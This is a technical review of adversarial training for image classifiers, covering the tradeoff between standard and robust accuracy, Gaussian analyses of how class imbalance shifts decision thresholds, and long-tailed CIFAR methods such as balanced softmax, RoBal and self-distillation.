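Adversarial training normally updates every parameter of a network. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start from a network with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet and update only about 5% of its parameters. To choose them, they run adversarial training for one pass through the data and pick the parameters with the largest average gradients. They freeze the rest, hoping to preserve what the network learned in ordinary training.

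On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, SAFT had 3.0 points more standard accuracy than LoRA and 2.8 points more robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. LoRA is a common technique that trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters. SAFT was also more robust than full adversarial training under all four attacks tested, including AutoAttack. On two other transformers, it came close to full adversarial training but did not beat it.

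The explanation for these gains is less certain. In a network given full adversarial fine-tuning, zeroing the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients reduced robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, but it also reduced standard accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%. These parameters matter for ordinary classification too, so SAFT doesn't neatly separate standard accuracy from robustness.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) instead restrict the attacker during training by leaving the most informative pixels unperturbed, so that the network can still learn from delicate features there. A person can mark these pixels, or a program can pick the smallest set that accounts for half of the total gradient. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of bird photographs, they report higher standard accuracy and equal or better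 robustness. Robustness improved most at small perturbation budgets, as the weak-feature account would predict, since a small attack leaves most delicate features usable and a large one erases them.

Other new methods lose some standard accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raises the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 5.0 points against an ensemble of attacks, but modestly lowers its standard accuracy.

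### What a remaining gap reveals about its cause

All these measurements compare trained networks, but the accuracy gap is defined for the best possible classifiers. A robust network may be less accurate because the data make some loss unavoidable, because it learned poorly, or because it was trained with labels that no longer fit the perturbed images. An eight-point loss alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

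The robust WRN-28-10 gained ten points of standard accuracy from training on generated images. Extra training images can't change a limit set by the data distribution, so the earlier loss of those ten points must have come from learning. The remaining eight-point loss may have the same cause, but the measurements don't establish that.

Even if a robust network matched the best ordinary one on unchanged images, the data could still force a tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy. For example, if the network had 75% robust accuracy, raising that to 85% might still lower its standard accuracy. Ruling out a tradeoff in the data would require a classifier that is as accurate as the best ordinary one and as robust as any classifier can be, and nobody knows the highest robust accuracy possible on photographs.

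A more decisive experiment would treat an image generator as the true distribution, so that the supply of images is unlimited. Researchers could train ordinary and robust networks on the same generated images, test both on new images from the same generator, and then increase the amount of data and the size of the networks together. If limited data causes the loss, the two standard accuracies should converge. If they level off at different values, the cause is the distribution, the definition of robustness, or some weakness of the networks and training methods that scale doesn't fix.

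Two experiments could separate these remaining causes. Researchers could test the definition of robustness by repeating the robust training with a smaller budget wherever the attack changes what people see, then checking whether standard accuracy recovers. They could test the training method by running it on artificial data with a known optimum, as Kumano did with Gaussian classes. The scaling runs by Bartoldson and colleagues show how robust networks improve with more generated images, but they lack a matching set of ordinary networks trained on the same images.

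## Whether imbalance widens the accuracy gap, and by which measure

Dobriban and colleagues write that the tradeoffs between standard and robust accuracy "grow when data is imbalanced". *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) restates their result as a tradeoff that worsens with imbalance. This is right close to balance, since balanced Gaussian classes have no accuracy gap under l2 attack and imbalanced ones do. But the gap doesn't keep growing as imbalance increases, and it can be tiny even when the minority class loses most of its accuracy.

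### The gap across class shares

The table below uses the l2 formulas with |μ| = 1 and ε = 0.5, as in the example with a 20% minority, and varies only the class shares. At these values, the Bayes threshold on t is q/2 and the robust threshold is q. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points between the optimal robust classifier and the Bayes classifier.

| Minority share | Accuracy gap | Minority accuracy, Bayes classifier | Minority accuracy, robust classifier | Rise in accuracy disparity | Loss of balanced accuracy |
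|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 84% | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.6 points | 72% | 56% | 20.2 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 62% | 35% | 30.8 | 11.7 |
| 10% | 1.9 points | 46% | 12% | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| 5% | 0.8 points | 32% | 3% | 29.9 | 14.3 |
| 1% | 0.05 points | 10% | 0.02% | 9.8 | 4.8 |

The accuracy gap peaks at about 2.5 points, when the minority makes up 17 or 18% of the data, and then falls almost to zero. The robust classifier increases accuracy disparity most, by 36 points, when the minority share is about 11%.

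When the minority class makes up 10% of the data, its accuracy falls by 34.5 points, but this lowers standard accuracy by only 3.45 points. The majority class gains 1.7 points, which adds back about 1.55. The resulting gap of 1.9 points barely reflects the minority's loss.

The gap has to shrink eventually, whatever the distribution, norm or budget. Always answering with the majority class gives a standard and robust risk equal to the minority share π. The optimal robust classifier has a robust risk no higher than this, and its standard risk is no higher than its robust risk. Therefore

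accuracy gap ≤ π - Bayes risk

With a 1% minority, the Bayes classifier has a standard risk of 0.95%, so the gap can be at most 0.05 points, and it is almost exactly that large. Both classifiers nearly always predict the majority class, so their predictions rarely differ.

The position of the peak depends on how well the classes are separated. If we double both the distance between the means and the budget, the gap peaks at 0.7 points, when the minority class makes up about 7% of the data. At high imbalance, a Bayes classifier that can still recognise the rare class has more accuracy to lose.

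The optimal robust classifier lowers the minority's accuracy under attack as well as its standard accuracy. When the minority is 10% of the data, the Bayes classifier gets 27% of it right under attack, while the optimal robust classifier gets 4%. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) proves a similar result for two Gaussian classes under a different attack model. In that setting, robust training leaves the smaller class less robust than ordinary training does, and the class's standard and robust errors both rise with the imbalance ratio. The optimal robust classifier minimises total robust risk, and when one class is rare, it does so by sacrificing accuracy on that class.

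### When balance gives the smallest gap

Under l-infinity attacks, an accuracy gap can exist even when the classes are equal in size, so imbalance may either widen or narrow it. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove a condition that separates the two cases.

Take independent coordinates with variance 1, and let ν again be the soft-thresholded means. Two lengths describe the robust classifier:

- n = |ν|, the distance of the attacked class means from the midpoint
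- m = μ·ν/|ν|, the distance of the original means from the midpoint, measured along the robust classifier's direction

Its standard risk is then

π Φ(q/(2n) - m) + (1 - π) Φ(-q/(2n) - m)

For the Bayes classifier, m and n both equal |μ|. Close to balance, q is small, and expanding the formula gives a change in standard risk of

φ(m) (m - 2n) q² / (8n²)

where φ is the standard normal density. The same expression with m = n = |μ| gives the change for the Bayes classifier, which is always negative, because unequal classes are easier to classify by standard accuracy. Subtracting one from the other shows that the accuracy gap is smallest at balance, compared with slight imbalance, exactly when

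φ(m) (2n - m) / n² < φ(|μ|) / |μ|

The theorem holds for any shared covariance and also describes the rest of the curve. If the condition holds, the gap dips at balance and peaks once on either side, a case Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues call the "surprising" regime. Otherwise, the gap peaks only at balance.

If all the means have the same absolute value, the attack doesn't change the classifier's direction, so m = |μ|. The condition then reduces to (|μ| - n)² > 0, which is always true. The l2 attack in the table also leaves the direction unchanged, and its gap has the same shape.

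When some features are weak, imbalance can narrow the accuracy gap as soon as the classes become unequal. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 2, sixteen have means of 0.4, and the l-infinity budget is 0.5, so that the robust classifier uses only the first coordinate. The accuracy gap is 1.75 points with equal classes, 1.39 points with a 20% minority, and 1.02 points with a 10% minority. Imbalance still increases the harm to the minority, whose accuracy falls under robustness by 1.75 points when the classes are equal and by 5.1 points when its share is 20%.

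The robust classifier's standard risk can also be lowest when the classes are balanced, but only if m exceeds 2n. In the l2 example with |μ| = 1, this happens at budgets above 0.5. At ε = 0.75, the robust classifier's standard risk rises from 15.9% with equal classes to 22.9% with a 30% minority, while the Bayes risk falls from 15.9% to 13.9%. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that a large enough budget generally produces this pattern. In their example, with means of (1.5, 2, 4) and variances of 3, the formula gives this pattern for every budget between 2 and the largest mean, 4.

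### Turning and shrinking the weights

Hu and colleagues use the same two lengths to explain why robustness affects the two classes differently. For Gaussian classes with any shared covariance and any of the usual norms, the standard errors of the robust classifier have the form

minority error = Φ(q/(2n) - m)

majority error = Φ(-q/(2n) - m)

Robustness lowers m when it turns the weights away from the Bayes direction, which raises the error on both classes. It also lowers n, because the robust weights are always shorter than the Bayes weights. If the classes are unequal in size, shorter weights move the boundary further towards the minority, which raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's. If they are equal, q is zero and only the change in direction affects the errors.

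Accuracy disparity is the difference between the two errors, which equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls within q/(2n) of -m. Shrinking the weights widens this interval, and turning them moves its centre towards zero, where the normal density is higher. Both changes raise the disparity, so the paper's summary slightly oversimplifies when it attributes the drop in accuracy to the turn and the added disparity to class imbalance.

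Hu and colleagues prove that robustness increases disparity whenever Gaussian classes are unequal in size. They also prove that the increase grows with the imbalance ratio as long as the robust classifier classifies at least half of the minority class correctly. In the l2 table, this guarantee covers minority shares down to 27%, but the increase keeps growing until the share falls to about 11%.

Their main example has four strong features with a mean of 1 and 48 weak ones with a mean of 0.5. The l-infinity budget is 0.75, and the imbalance ratio is e², or about 7.4, so the minority makes up 12% of the data. The middle row below separates the two effects by giving the robust direction the threshold that is best for standard risk:

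| Classifier | Minority error | Majority error | Standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Robust direction, best standard threshold | 6.7% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Optimal robust classifier | 50% | 0.003% | 6.0% |

The Bayes classifier makes almost no mistakes on unchanged inputs. Dropping the weak features raises the error on both classes, and moving the threshold then raises the minority class's error from 6.7% to 50%. If the classes were equally common, the optimal robust classifier would misclassify only 2.3% of each.

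The numbers are extreme because the budget is three quarters of the largest mean. Under attack, the optimal robust classifier has a risk of 11.7%, hardly better than the 11.9% from always predicting the majority class. It and the Bayes classifier both get 6.7% of the minority class right under attack, so all of its improvement in robust accuracy over the Bayes classifier is on the majority class.

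Hu and colleagues also connect the shrinking to linear regression. The equation for the robust weights has the same form as that for regression with a penalty on large weights, and a larger budget ε corresponds to a stronger penalty. For an l-infinity attack, the penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights. This is the lasso, which sets small weights to exactly zero, as happens to the weights of the weak features here.

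### Experiments at ratios from 1 to 10

To test the theory, Hu and colleagues trained ordinary and robust classifiers on pairs of classes, removing examples from one class to reach majority-to-minority ratios of 2, 5 and 10. They used linear classifiers for synthetic Gaussian data with 100 coordinates and for the MNIST digits 1 and 7, a small two-layer network for cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 for cars and edible fruit from ImageNet. They removed test examples in the same proportions, so the minority class counts for less in the overall accuracy.

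These are the results for the largest of three budgets under one of the two norms they tried. (The paper's tables contradict one another on which norm it was.) The arrows lead from the ordinary classifier to the robust one:

| Data | Measure | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Gaussian | Minority accuracy | 100% → 84% | 100% → 73% | 100% → 15% | 100% → 5% |
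| | Loss of standard accuracy | 16 points | 15 points | 14 points | 9 points |
| MNIST | Minority accuracy | 99% → 96% | 99% → 95% | 98% → 91% | 97% → 88% |
| | Loss of standard accuracy | 2 points | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| CIFAR-10 | Minority accuracy | 74% → 85% | 33% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | Loss of standard accuracy | 21 points | 4 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| ImageNet | Minority accuracy | 99% → 94% | 98% → 89% | 97% → 66% | 95% → 49% |
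| | Loss of standard accuracy | 5 points | 6 points | 6 points | 5 points |

On the synthetic data, MNIST and ImageNet, robust training lowers accuracy on the minority class more as imbalance grows, as the theory predicts. But the loss of overall standard accuracy shrinks on three of the four datasets and hardly changes on ImageNet, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that imbalance reduces the tradeoff.

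Hu and colleagues attribute the shrinking accuracy loss to the growing influence of the majority class, which makes ordinary and robust classifiers behave more alike. That explanation fits CIFAR-10, where at a ratio of 10 both networks always predict the majority and score 91%, but not the synthetic data, where the ordinary classifier still classifies every minority example correctly. The limit on the gap explains the synthetic result better. At a ratio of 10 the minority is 9.1% of the data, so misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by at most 9.1 points, and the robust classifier loses 9.

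Robust training can widen the difference in accuracy between classes even when they are the same size. In the CIFAR-10 networks trained at a ratio of 1, it raised accuracy from 74% to 85% on the class that is the minority in the imbalanced experiments, but lowered it from 71% to 19% on the other class. Hu and colleagues attribute this to cats being harder to learn than dogs. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) proves, for a Gaussian model with one harder class, that robust classifiers can widen the difference between classes.

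### Heavy-tailed data

Hu and colleagues also examined whether their conclusions depend on the Gaussian's thin tails. They replaced the Gaussian with the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, and considered the best linear classifiers under l-infinity attack.

With Cauchy noise and equal classes, robustness does not reduce standard accuracy. The noise in a weighted sum of Cauchy coordinates grows with the sum of the absolute weights, and so does the amount by which an l-infinity attacker can shift the weighted sum. The same weights are therefore best for both standard and robust accuracy.

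With unequal classes, they prove two results that differ from the Gaussian case:

- If the imbalance ratio is at least 2 + 4D², where D is the largest difference between the class means in any coordinate, the ordinary and robust classifiers both always predict the majority. Robustness then leaves the disparity unchanged.
- If the means are far enough apart for the ratio and budget, robustness lowers the disparity.

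The second result occurs, for example, when a single coordinate has class means of 5 and -5, the majority is four times as common as the minority, and the budget is 2. The best threshold is 1.74 for standard accuracy and 1.13 for robust accuracy, so the boundary moves away from the minority. Minority accuracy rises from 90.5% to 92.0%, and disparity falls from 4.8 to 2.9 points.

The direction changes because the best threshold depends on the distance between the classes differently for Gaussian and Cauchy distributions. The Gaussian threshold is inversely proportional to that distance, so an attacker who brings the classes closer together pushes the threshold outwards. For well-separated Cauchy classes, the threshold is roughly proportional to the distance, so the same attack pulls it inwards.

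Disparity can still rise when the tails are heavy. If the budget in this example increases to 4.5, the optimal robust linear classifier always predicts the majority, while the ordinary one still gets 90.5% of the minority right. Disparity is 4.8 points for the ordinary classifier and 100 for the robust one. Neither theorem covers this case, in which the attack removes most of the signal that the ordinary classifier can still use.

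Hu and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 behaves like the Cauchy case because its images are more scattered than MNIST's, but their evidence is weak. They rescaled the images of each class so that the coordinates were uncorrelated and had variance 1, then counted the images further than √d from the class mean, where d is the number of coordinates. The share was 52% for both CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 13% and 16% for MNIST. But this rescaling makes the average squared distance equal to d, and in a high-dimensional Gaussian about half of the points lie beyond √d. Heavy tails should make the share smaller, since a few very distant points then account for much of the average, so by this measure CIFAR-10 looks more Gaussian than MNIST.

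Overlap between the classes is a simpler explanation. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is only 72% accurate when the classes are balanced. For two equally spread Gaussian classes with that much overlap, the Bayes classifier would classify only 8% of the minority correctly at a ratio of 10, so robust training could lower minority accuracy only slightly. The l2 table shows the same rise and fall in disparity without any heavy tails. When Hu and colleagues used ordinary training on the same CIFAR-10 data with a deeper network, VGG-11, minority accuracy at a ratio of 10 rose from 0% to 23%. They considered this change too small to matter, but it would allow robust training to increase the disparity by as much as 23 points.

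### Counting both classes equally

All these optimal classifiers minimise a risk that weights each class by its size. Suppose we instead use balanced risk, the average of the two class errors, both with and without an attacker. The balanced risk of any classifier equals its ordinary risk on data with equal classes, because changing the class shares doesn't change how the inputs of each class are distributed. Every result for equal classes therefore applies, however rare the minority class is.

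For two Gaussian classes with independent, equally noisy coordinates, standard and adversarial accuracy do not conflict under l2 attacks. The best threshold is t = 0 with or without an attacker, for every attack budget below |μ|. In the example with a 20% minority, a classifier with this threshold gets 84% of each class right on unchanged inputs and 69% under attack.

Under l-infinity attack, the conflict from weak features remains, because weighting the classes equally moves the threshold but doesn't restore the features that the robust classifier drops. In the example with four strong and 48 weak features, equal weighting reduces the robust classifier's minority error from 50% to 2.3%. The Bayes classifier for equal classes has an error of 0.003%, so there is still a balanced accuracy gap of 2.3 points.

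More generally, if a mistake on the minority counts k times as much as a mistake on the majority, the log-odds q in all the formulas become

ln((1 - π)/π) - ln k

They are zero when k equals the imbalance ratio. A smaller k leaves some of the l2 conflict, and a larger k reverses it, so that robustness moves the boundary into the majority class instead.

Equal weights remove the conflict by changing the goal, and this has a price when the majority's errors matter in proportion to their number. With a 20% minority and the original class shares, the balanced classifier has 84.1% standard accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the Bayes classifier. Its robust accuracy is 69.1%, compared with 81.4% for the optimal robust classifier and 80% for always predicting the majority. Whether the better balance justifies these losses depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake. (Also, equal weights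 don't help when equal classes already conflict for another reason, such as different spreads or a third class in the middle.)

A trainer can also correct the threshold by giving the attacker a different budget for each class. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) proves for a Gaussian model that adversarial training with one common budget hurts the smaller class, and that unequal budgets can reduce the difference between the classes. In the l2 example, if training perturbs the 20% minority by up to 0.5 and leaves the majority unchanged, the best threshold is 0.67, which is close to the Bayes threshold of 0.69 and far from the usual robust threshold of 1.39. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) finds in a linear Gaussian model that a single bias term from imbalance affects both standard and robust risk, so offsetting it should improve both.

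### Rare subgroups within equal classes

Classes of equal size can contain subgroups of very different sizes. For example, most photographs of water birds show water in the background, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background and fail on water birds photographed on land. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) finds that adversarial perturbations sometimes help such a subgroup.

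Their Gaussian model has a core feature, which always indicates the correct class, and a spurious feature, which does so in only a share of the training data, such as 95%. The test data contain equal numbers of inputs on which the two features agree and disagree, so relying on the spurious feature lowers test accuracy. To make the analysis tractable, they train one linear classifier on unchanged data, use it to perturb the training data once, and train a second classifier on the result. They then compare the two on unchanged test inputs.

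Perturbations limited in the l2 norm generally lowered accuracy on the balanced test data. Those limited in the l-infinity norm could raise accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious feature did.

A rough calculation with a linear classifier explains the pattern. Let the core feature have a mean of μ₁ and the spurious one a mean of μ₂ when it points to the correct class, which happens in a share a of the data. Averaged over the whole class, the spurious feature's mean is only (2a - 1)μ₂. An l-infinity attack subtracts the same ε from both averages, so it takes a larger fraction of the smaller one. It therefore reduces reliance on the spurious feature when

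(2a - 1)μ₂ < μ₁

With μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 1.5, the left side is 0.75 if the spurious feature is right 75% of the time and 1.35 if it is right 95% of the time. The perturbation should help in the first case and hurt in the second. An l2 attack instead reduces each feature's signal in proportion to the feature's weight. The spurious feature varies more within each class, so its weight is small relative to its average, and it loses a smaller fraction of its signal than the core feature does. The retrained classifier then relies more on the spurious feature.

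Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with full adversarial training, but only on synthetic data with two features. The budget in their theoretical calculations was also very small, 0.01 for means between 0.5 and 3. They left real images for later work, partly because nobody has a good way to measure how well a real feature separates the classes.

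## Imbalance in trained networks and what rebalancing recovers

The Gaussian results describe the best possible classifiers for a known distribution, but a deep network has to learn from a finite set of images. Researchers mostly study imbalance in networks using long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, they keep all 5,000 training images of the first class, airplanes, and remove images from the others so that class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next. With an imbalance ratio of 50, the class sizes are 5,000, 3,237, 2,096 and so on, down to 100 for the last class, trucks. About 14,000 of the original 50,000 images remain.

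The test set usually stays balanced, with 1,000 images per class, because a thinned test set would contain too few images of the rare classes to measure accuracy on them well. *Taming the Long Tail* adds that an attacker can target a rare class, so a class's frequency is a poor predictor of how often it will be attacked.

These papers measure accuracy on balanced test sets, where every class counts equally, so they report balanced accuracy, but the training loss still weights each class by its size. The accuracy lost to robustness can therefore look much larger than it would on test data with the same imbalance as the training data. In the Gaussian example with a 20% minority, the optimal robust classifier loses 2.5 points of standard accuracy but 11.7 points of balanced accuracy.

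*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) appears to use a long-tailed test set. At an imbalance ratio of 10, nearly all its per-class percentages match whole numbers of correctly classified images out of 278 dogs, 215 frogs, 166 horses, 129 ships and 100 trucks. The paper averages accuracy over classes, so its results measure the same thing as accuracy on a balanced test set, but a single truck image changes the accuracy on trucks by one percentage point.

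### What adversarial training does to the smallest class

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* reports results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Plain adversarial training gave 52.7% standard accuracy over all ten classes but only 12.7% on trucks. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy fell to 29.3% overall and 1.0% on trucks. TRADES did worse on trucks, with 6.7% standard accuracy and 0.8% under attack.

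To show that adversarial training itself contributes to this, one has to compare it with ordinary training. The paper does so first in a Gaussian model, where the majority is r times as common as the minority. There are d independent coordinates with variance 1, and each has mean η in one class and -η in the other. Because the means are all equal in size, an l-infinity attack with a budget below η changes only the threshold. The minority's robust error is

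Bayes classifier: Φ( -√d (η - ε) + ln r / (2√d η) )

optimal robust classifier: Φ( -√d (η - ε) + ln r / (2√d (η - ε)) )

The second is larger whenever r exceeds 1. With two coordinates, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, both classifiers have 76% robust accuracy on each class when the classes are equal in size. At a ratio of 5, robust accuracy on the minority class is 55% for the Bayes classifier and 33% for the optimal robust classifier.

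The paper then compares ordinary and robust networks trained on CIFAR-10 at several imbalance ratios, under attacks with a budget of 2/255. The robust networks were more accurate over all classes combined, but the ordinary networks were more accurate on the smallest class, as the theorem predicts. This reversal probably matters only at small budgets. At 8/255, ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy on any class, so a robust network can hardly do worse.

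### Fewer examples and harder classes

A rare class also gives a network fewer examples to learn from, which would hurt it even without an attacker. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, analyse this effect for two Gaussian classes when the number of examples is proportional to the number of coordinates. They train a support vector machine on unchanged data that it can separate perfectly. On new inputs, its errors approach

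minority error = Φ(-ρ|μ| - b)

majority error = Φ(-ρ|μ| + b)

Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and μ, and b is the learned offset, which is negative. With too few examples, ρ is below 1, which raises both errors. The negative offset shifts errors from the majority class to the minority class.

The minority class suffers more because the classifier can easily fit its few training examples. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 coordinates and a 15% minority, more than half of the minority's training examples lay exactly on the margin, the smallest distance from the boundary that the classifier allows. The classifier had adapted to those particular examples, and many similar new inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

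A common remedy is to demand a larger margin for the minority. Lyu and colleagues prove that this changes only the offset b, not the direction of the weights. The best choice of margin sets b to zero, so both classes have the error Φ(-ρ|μ|). But if the total number of examples is fixed, this error still rises as the minority shrinks, because rebalancing corrects the offset but can't make up for missing examples. Robust accuracy generally needs more examples than standard accuracy, so the accuracy lost to missing examples should be greater under attack.

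One experiment in the self-distillation paper helps to separate the two effects. It used CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 10 and balanced the training set by repeating images from the small classes and discarding images from the large ones. On the ten smallest classes, adversarial training on the balanced set gave 34.6% standard accuracy, compared with 20.4% on the original set, and accuracy under PGD rose from 7.7% to 14.1%. The balanced set contained no new images of the small classes, so scarcity can't explain the accuracy recovered by balancing. The two runs also differed in length and batch size, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Over all 100 classes, standard accuracy fell from 42.7% to 35.7%, because the large classes had lost up to half of their images.

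*To be Robust or to be Fair* proves in a Gaussian model that robustness can also hurt the harder of two equally common classes. For example, suppose the two classes lie on a line, with means of -2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the classifier may use only one threshold. The threshold with the lowest standard risk gives errors of 4.8% on the narrow class and 12.1% on the wide one. The most robust threshold for an attack budget of 1 changes these errors, still measured without an attack, to 1.3% and 18.9%. The boundary moves towards the wide class, just as it moves towards a rare class when class sizes differ.

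The results in *TAET* show that class size alone doesn't determine which classes do badly. At an imbalance ratio of 10, the training set has about 1,390 images of dogs and 650 of ships, but a model trained with plain adversarial training classified 51% of dogs and 64% of ships correctly. CIFAR-10 benchmarks nearly always put the classes in the same order of size, with trucks the rarest, so the results for trucks reflect both their rarity and whatever else makes them easy or hard to classify. Repeating the experiments with a different class as the rarest each time would separate the two effects.

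### Where the training loss puts the threshold

The Gaussian formulas give the classifier with the fewest mistakes under attack, but networks minimise a smooth loss instead. Dobriban and colleagues study whether this gives the same result for linear classifiers. Their losses depend on the margin under attack,

y(w·x + b) - ε‖w‖\*

where ‖w‖\* is the Euclidean length of w for an l2 attack and the sum of its absolute values for an l-infinity attack. They prove that if b is fixed at zero, minimising any strictly decreasing loss gives weights in the same direction as minimising the robust risk. They also state that with a free offset, the best weights stay the same and the best offset is zero, provided that the loss is convex or the classes are equally common.

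The extension to convex losses has a gap. In the Gaussian model the margin can be written as

w·μ - ε‖w‖\* + |w|z + by

where z is a standard normal variable that doesn't depend on y. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, to remove the term by. That works only if by averages to zero. Its average is b(2π - 1), so for a non-zero offset the step requires equal classes. It also requires convexity, so the proof needs both conditions together.

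The logistic loss provides a counterexample. In the l2 model with unequal classes, an attacker can again ignore the classifier and move the class means to μ' and -μ'. For any w and b, the loss under the strongest attack is at least the ordinary loss on this shifted data. The logistic loss on the shifted data is lowest when w·x + b equals the true log-odds, 2x·μ' - q. For these weights, the simple attack is also the strongest, so they minimise the adversarial loss too, with an offset of -q rather than zero.

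This classifier predicts +1 when x·μ' is at least q/2, so it is the optimal robust classifier. The theorem's claim about the offset is therefore wrong for unequal classes, but the logistic loss still leads to the optimal offset. The same argument works for l-infinity attacks, with ν in place of μ'.

Other convex losses can do worse. The hinge loss is zero for margins above 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. In the example with a 20% minority, |μ| = 1 and ε = 0.5, the adversarial hinge loss is lowest when all the weights are zero and the offset is -1. The classifier then always predicts the majority class, and its robust risk is 20% instead of the optimal 18.6%. Without an attacker, the classifier that minimizes the hinge loss in this example still predicts both classes.

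The part of the theorem about direction still holds. For any fixed offset and length of w, a decreasing loss is lowest when w·μ - ε‖w‖\* is largest, whatever the class sizes. Imbalance therefore affects the offset, which the simplest remedies are meant to correct.

### Reweighting and balanced softmax

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight for its class. In the Gaussian model with logistic loss, weighting the minority class by the imbalance ratio puts the boundary halfway between the classes.

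*Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) found that reweighting works much less well in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. In two-class experiments, giving the small class more weight raised its accuracy after both kinds of training. However, the large class lost much more accuracy after adversarial training than after ordinary training, where the drop was small.

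The weak-feature account can explain the difference. In the example with four strong and 48 weak features, moving the boundary to the middle raises the Bayes classifier's majority error from 0.001% to 0.003%. For the optimal robust classifier, which ignores the weak features, it rises from 0.003% to 2.3%. The robust classifier separates the classes less well, so moving its boundary increases the majority error more. Any other method that moves the boundary without improving the features would have the same problem.

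Reweighting has a second weakness. Lyu and colleagues note that the traditional corrections for imbalance are typically ineffective when a linear classifier can fit every training example. Continued training then drives the classifier towards the one with the largest margin, which depends on the positions of the examples rather than their weights.

Balanced softmax corrects the class scores instead. Write zᵢ for the network's score for class i and nᵢ for the number of training examples in that class. The loss on an example of class y is

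-ln( n_y^τ exp(z_y) / Σ nᵢ^τ exp(zᵢ) )

This is the usual loss after adding τ ln nᵢ to each score. The added terms are left out at test time. With τ = 1 and an imbalance ratio of 50, the term added during training is larger for airplanes than for trucks by ln 50, or about 3.9. The network can therefore fit the training frequencies without lowering its own score for trucks, and without the added terms, its scores are those for equally common classes. In the two-class Gaussian model with unlimited data, this adjustment has exactly the same effect as reweighting by the imbalance ratio.

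*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021) introduced RoBal, the first method designed for this setting. RoBal uses balanced softmax and also changes the network's last layer. An ordinary last layer computes each class's score from the lengths of the feature vector and the class's weight vector, the angle between them, and an offset. The paper found that the weight vectors tend to be shorter for rarer classes, which reduces the influence of those classes' features on the prediction. RoBal removes the effect of length by using only the angle.

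*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) analyzed the components of RoBal and identified balanced softmax as the critical one. Its simpler method, AT-BSL, combines adversarial training with that loss alone. The paper also found that data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduces robust overfitting, the tendency of robust accuracy on new images to peak and then fall as training continues. Augmentation also raised robustness more than expected, which the paper attributes to the greater variety of examples, based on its experiments.

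### Self-distillation

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* tries to recover more accuracy on the small classes in three steps:

1. It builds a balanced training set by repeating images from small classes and discarding images from large ones.
2. It adversarially trains a first network, the teacher, on that set.
3. It trains a second network of the same design on the full long-tailed set. The loss is balanced softmax on attacked images plus a penalty for differing from the teacher's output on the unattacked versions.

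The teacher has low overall accuracy but does relatively well on small classes, and the second network learns from both the teacher and the images that the balanced set left out. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50. Each row uses the training checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Trucks, unchanged | Trucks under PGD |
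|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.7% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 28.8% | 70.4% | 33.1% |
| AT-BSL | 68.4% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 22.0% |
| Self-distillation | 70.8% | 34.3% | 73.8% | 36.9% |

Balanced softmax alone accounts for most of the improvement over plain adversarial training. RoBal's reported accuracy on trucks under attack is probably too high, because its overall robust accuracy drops from 35.3% under PGD to 28.8% under AutoAttack, nearly twice the drop for AT-BSL.

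Self-distillation also reduces robust overfitting. AT-BSL's accuracy on attacked truck images had fallen from 22.0% to 8.7% by the end of training, but with self-distillation it barely changed. Augmentation provides some of the same benefit. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 10, AT-BSL with random augmentation had 48.4% standard and 18.6% robust accuracy, compared with 46.1% and 18.7% for self-distillation without augmentation. Self-distillation did better on the ten smallest classes, and combining it with augmentation gave the best overall results, with 50.1% standard and 20.1% robust accuracy.

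### Two-stage training

TAET trains for 40 epochs (passes through the data) on the usual loss, uncorrected for imbalance, then switches to adversarial training with a three-term loss. The first term is the average of the class losses, which amounts to weighting each example by the inverse of its class size. The second is the variance of the class losses, and the third is the sum of the squares of each class's share of the total loss.

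Wang and colleagues describe the third term as an emphasis on rare classes, but it contains no class sizes. Like the second term, it is lowest when all classes have the same loss, so it also helps common classes that are hard to learn.

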